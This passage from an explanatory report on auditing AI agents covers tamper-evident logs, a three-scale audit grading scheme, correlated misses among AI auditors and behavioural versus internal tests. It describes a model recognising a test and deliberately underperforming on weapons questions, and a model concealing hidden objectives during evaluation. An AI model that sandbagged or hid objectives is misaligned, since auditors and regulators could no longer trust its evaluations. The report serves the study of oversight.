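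Log designs differ in how they handle missing entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *HANSARD* (2026) numbers the messages on each channel it monitors, so a missing message leaves a gap, but it can't detect messages sent by other routes. An auditor of Lowick's trial could check Lowick's log against a second record, the payments made by the contractor that recruited the volunteers.

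Disproving a claim takes much less evidence. One outside email and a complete record of approvals with none for it are enough. Zhao therefore wants auditors to have three verdicts (supported, contradicted and undecidable) and to name the missing record whenever they choose undecidable. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the company should also specify the policy, the period, the records and who writes them. This would stop Lowick from deciding afterwards that a lost log didn't matter.

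### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits of AI agents on three scales, one of which is the strength of the evidence, and an audit's overall grade is its lowest score. They published the full scales in September 2026 and have since revised them.

| Score | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's technology shares with the system | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
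| 0 | The audited team reviews itself | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same bosses | Different version of the model, shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | Different model, vendor and tools | Signed logs whose hashes an outsider holds |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has a right of access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from an enclave or an equivalent proof |

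The middle scale matters because auditors increasingly use AI models themselves, and two similar models tend to overlook the same faults. If each misses a fault with probability *p* and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). If each misses one fault in ten, both miss 1 per cent of faults when their misses are independent, but about 5 per cent when the correlation is 0.44. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps very little. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive 0.44 from a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, which together provided about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges graded text rather than carrying out audits, so the figure is only a rough guide.

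In one example, a company's internal audit team checks an agent that matches invoices to orders. The team uses a second agent built on the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. The check scores 1 for the team, 0 for the model and 1 for the logs, so its grade is 0, the same as if the agent had reviewed itself. An outside firm using another vendor's model, a simple rule-based checker and records from an enclave would score 2, 3 and 3 on the same measures, for a grade of 2.

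The single grade can mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team with excellent technology and evidence (1, 3, 3) catches more faults in the worst case than an audit that scores 2 on every scale, even though the internal team gets a lower grade. They used assumed rather than measured values, and warn against treating the results as real detection rates. Publishing all three scores would avoid most of the problem with the single grade.

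A record can also score 3 and still cover less than a reader assumes. A company that checks published web pages found 74 addresses where its software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. Each hash was correct but covered only part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander now want each important record to state what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the observation finished.

### A genuine result from a poor test

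The signed statement for Lowick 5 shows where the score came from. The chip will sign a score of 100 per cent on 20 easy questions, and it will also sign the score of a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly on questions about weapons. Lowick could also rehearse outside the enclave with similar questions and take the official test only once it was confident of passing, although keeping the auditor's questions secret makes this harder.

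Researchers have broken the protection of some hardware enclaves, for example by misusing memory addresses. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that a reader can choose which one to trust. But each extra enclave holds another copy of the model weights and test questions, and one broken enclave could leak them.

### Claims that behavioural tests can't settle

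In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that even good behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective during testing gives the same answers as one that never had it. Zhao's proof about logs likewise relies on two different situations leaving identical evidence. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased by a given measure or can perform a particular dangerous task.

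Tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective, but they can change how likely one is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Lowick 5 has a hidden objective, that a model with one would pass the tests half the time, and that a model without one would always pass. If Lowick 5 passes, the chance falls to 11 per cent. If a model with a hidden objective would always recognise the tests and behave well, the chance stays at 20 per cent. The value of the tests therefore depends on how well the model can hide such an objective, which the tests may not measure.

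Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence for a claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. An outside verifier would try to reproduce the evidence in an enclave, judge it against thresholds set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. But behavioural tests already address claims about refusals fairly well, so a successful pilot would still not settle the claim about hidden objectives.

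They answer several objections:

- **Better tests and a structured safety argument are enough, as they are in aviation.** Engineers understand how aircraft fail, and physics limits what an aircraft can do. Nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models.
- **Methods for looking inside models are too immature.** That is why the pilot would be voluntary.
- **Internal evidence could be just as misleading and look more scientific.** Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection. They hope that three independent kinds of evidence will be harder to fool than one, and if the pilot fails, they want governments to ask companies for narrower claims.
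- **Developers can limit the damage a model could do whether or not it has hidden objectives.** This makes a deployment safer, but it doesn't show what the model is like.

The last objection deserves more weight than they give it, because regulators usually care more about whether a catastrophe will happen than about a model's objectives. An auditor can also check a safeguard, such as a rule that a person must approve certain actions, using the second records that Zhao recommends.

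The phrase "governance now demands" in their title is also too strong. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws and guidelines but checked only four against the original text, and they concede that many of these call for a documented process rather than proof. California's SB 53, for instance, requires a company to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, which it can do without proving anything about its model's objectives. Their argument applies more directly to companies' own claims, such as Anthropic's claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

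### What the rules require today

None of the main AI schemes requires developers to run their tests in an enclave or keep tamper-evident logs, though the EU AI Act does require logs. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, New York City's hiring law and ISO/IEC 42006 both deal with who the auditor is but not with the strength of the evidence. The British government's AI risk toolkit, published in September 2026, recommends logging and preserving records for investigators, but not making them tamper-evident.

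General security rules go a little further. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls that includes protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. A draft internet standard on AI agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but it has no legal force. In September 2026, two standards on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were close to completion.

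Companies also lack a common format for evidence. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts a format that US cloud providers use for security compliance. Its software hashes the training data and the model, compares the results with set limits, and can stop training when a check fails. In a trial on credit scoring, it flagged a disparity between age groups. But the software saves its records on the developer's computer, so the developer could replace them unless it gave the hashes to someone else.

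That step needs no special hardware, and it would help most in Illinois, where a developer may forbid its auditor to copy documents. The hash of a long test log is about 64 characters and reveals nothing useful about the contents. If Lowick's auditor could keep the hash of every file she read, the Attorney General could later check whether Lowick had handed over the same files. The Illinois Act also lets Lowick restrict note-taking, so it could still refuse, but it could hardly claim that the hashes would expose its secrets.
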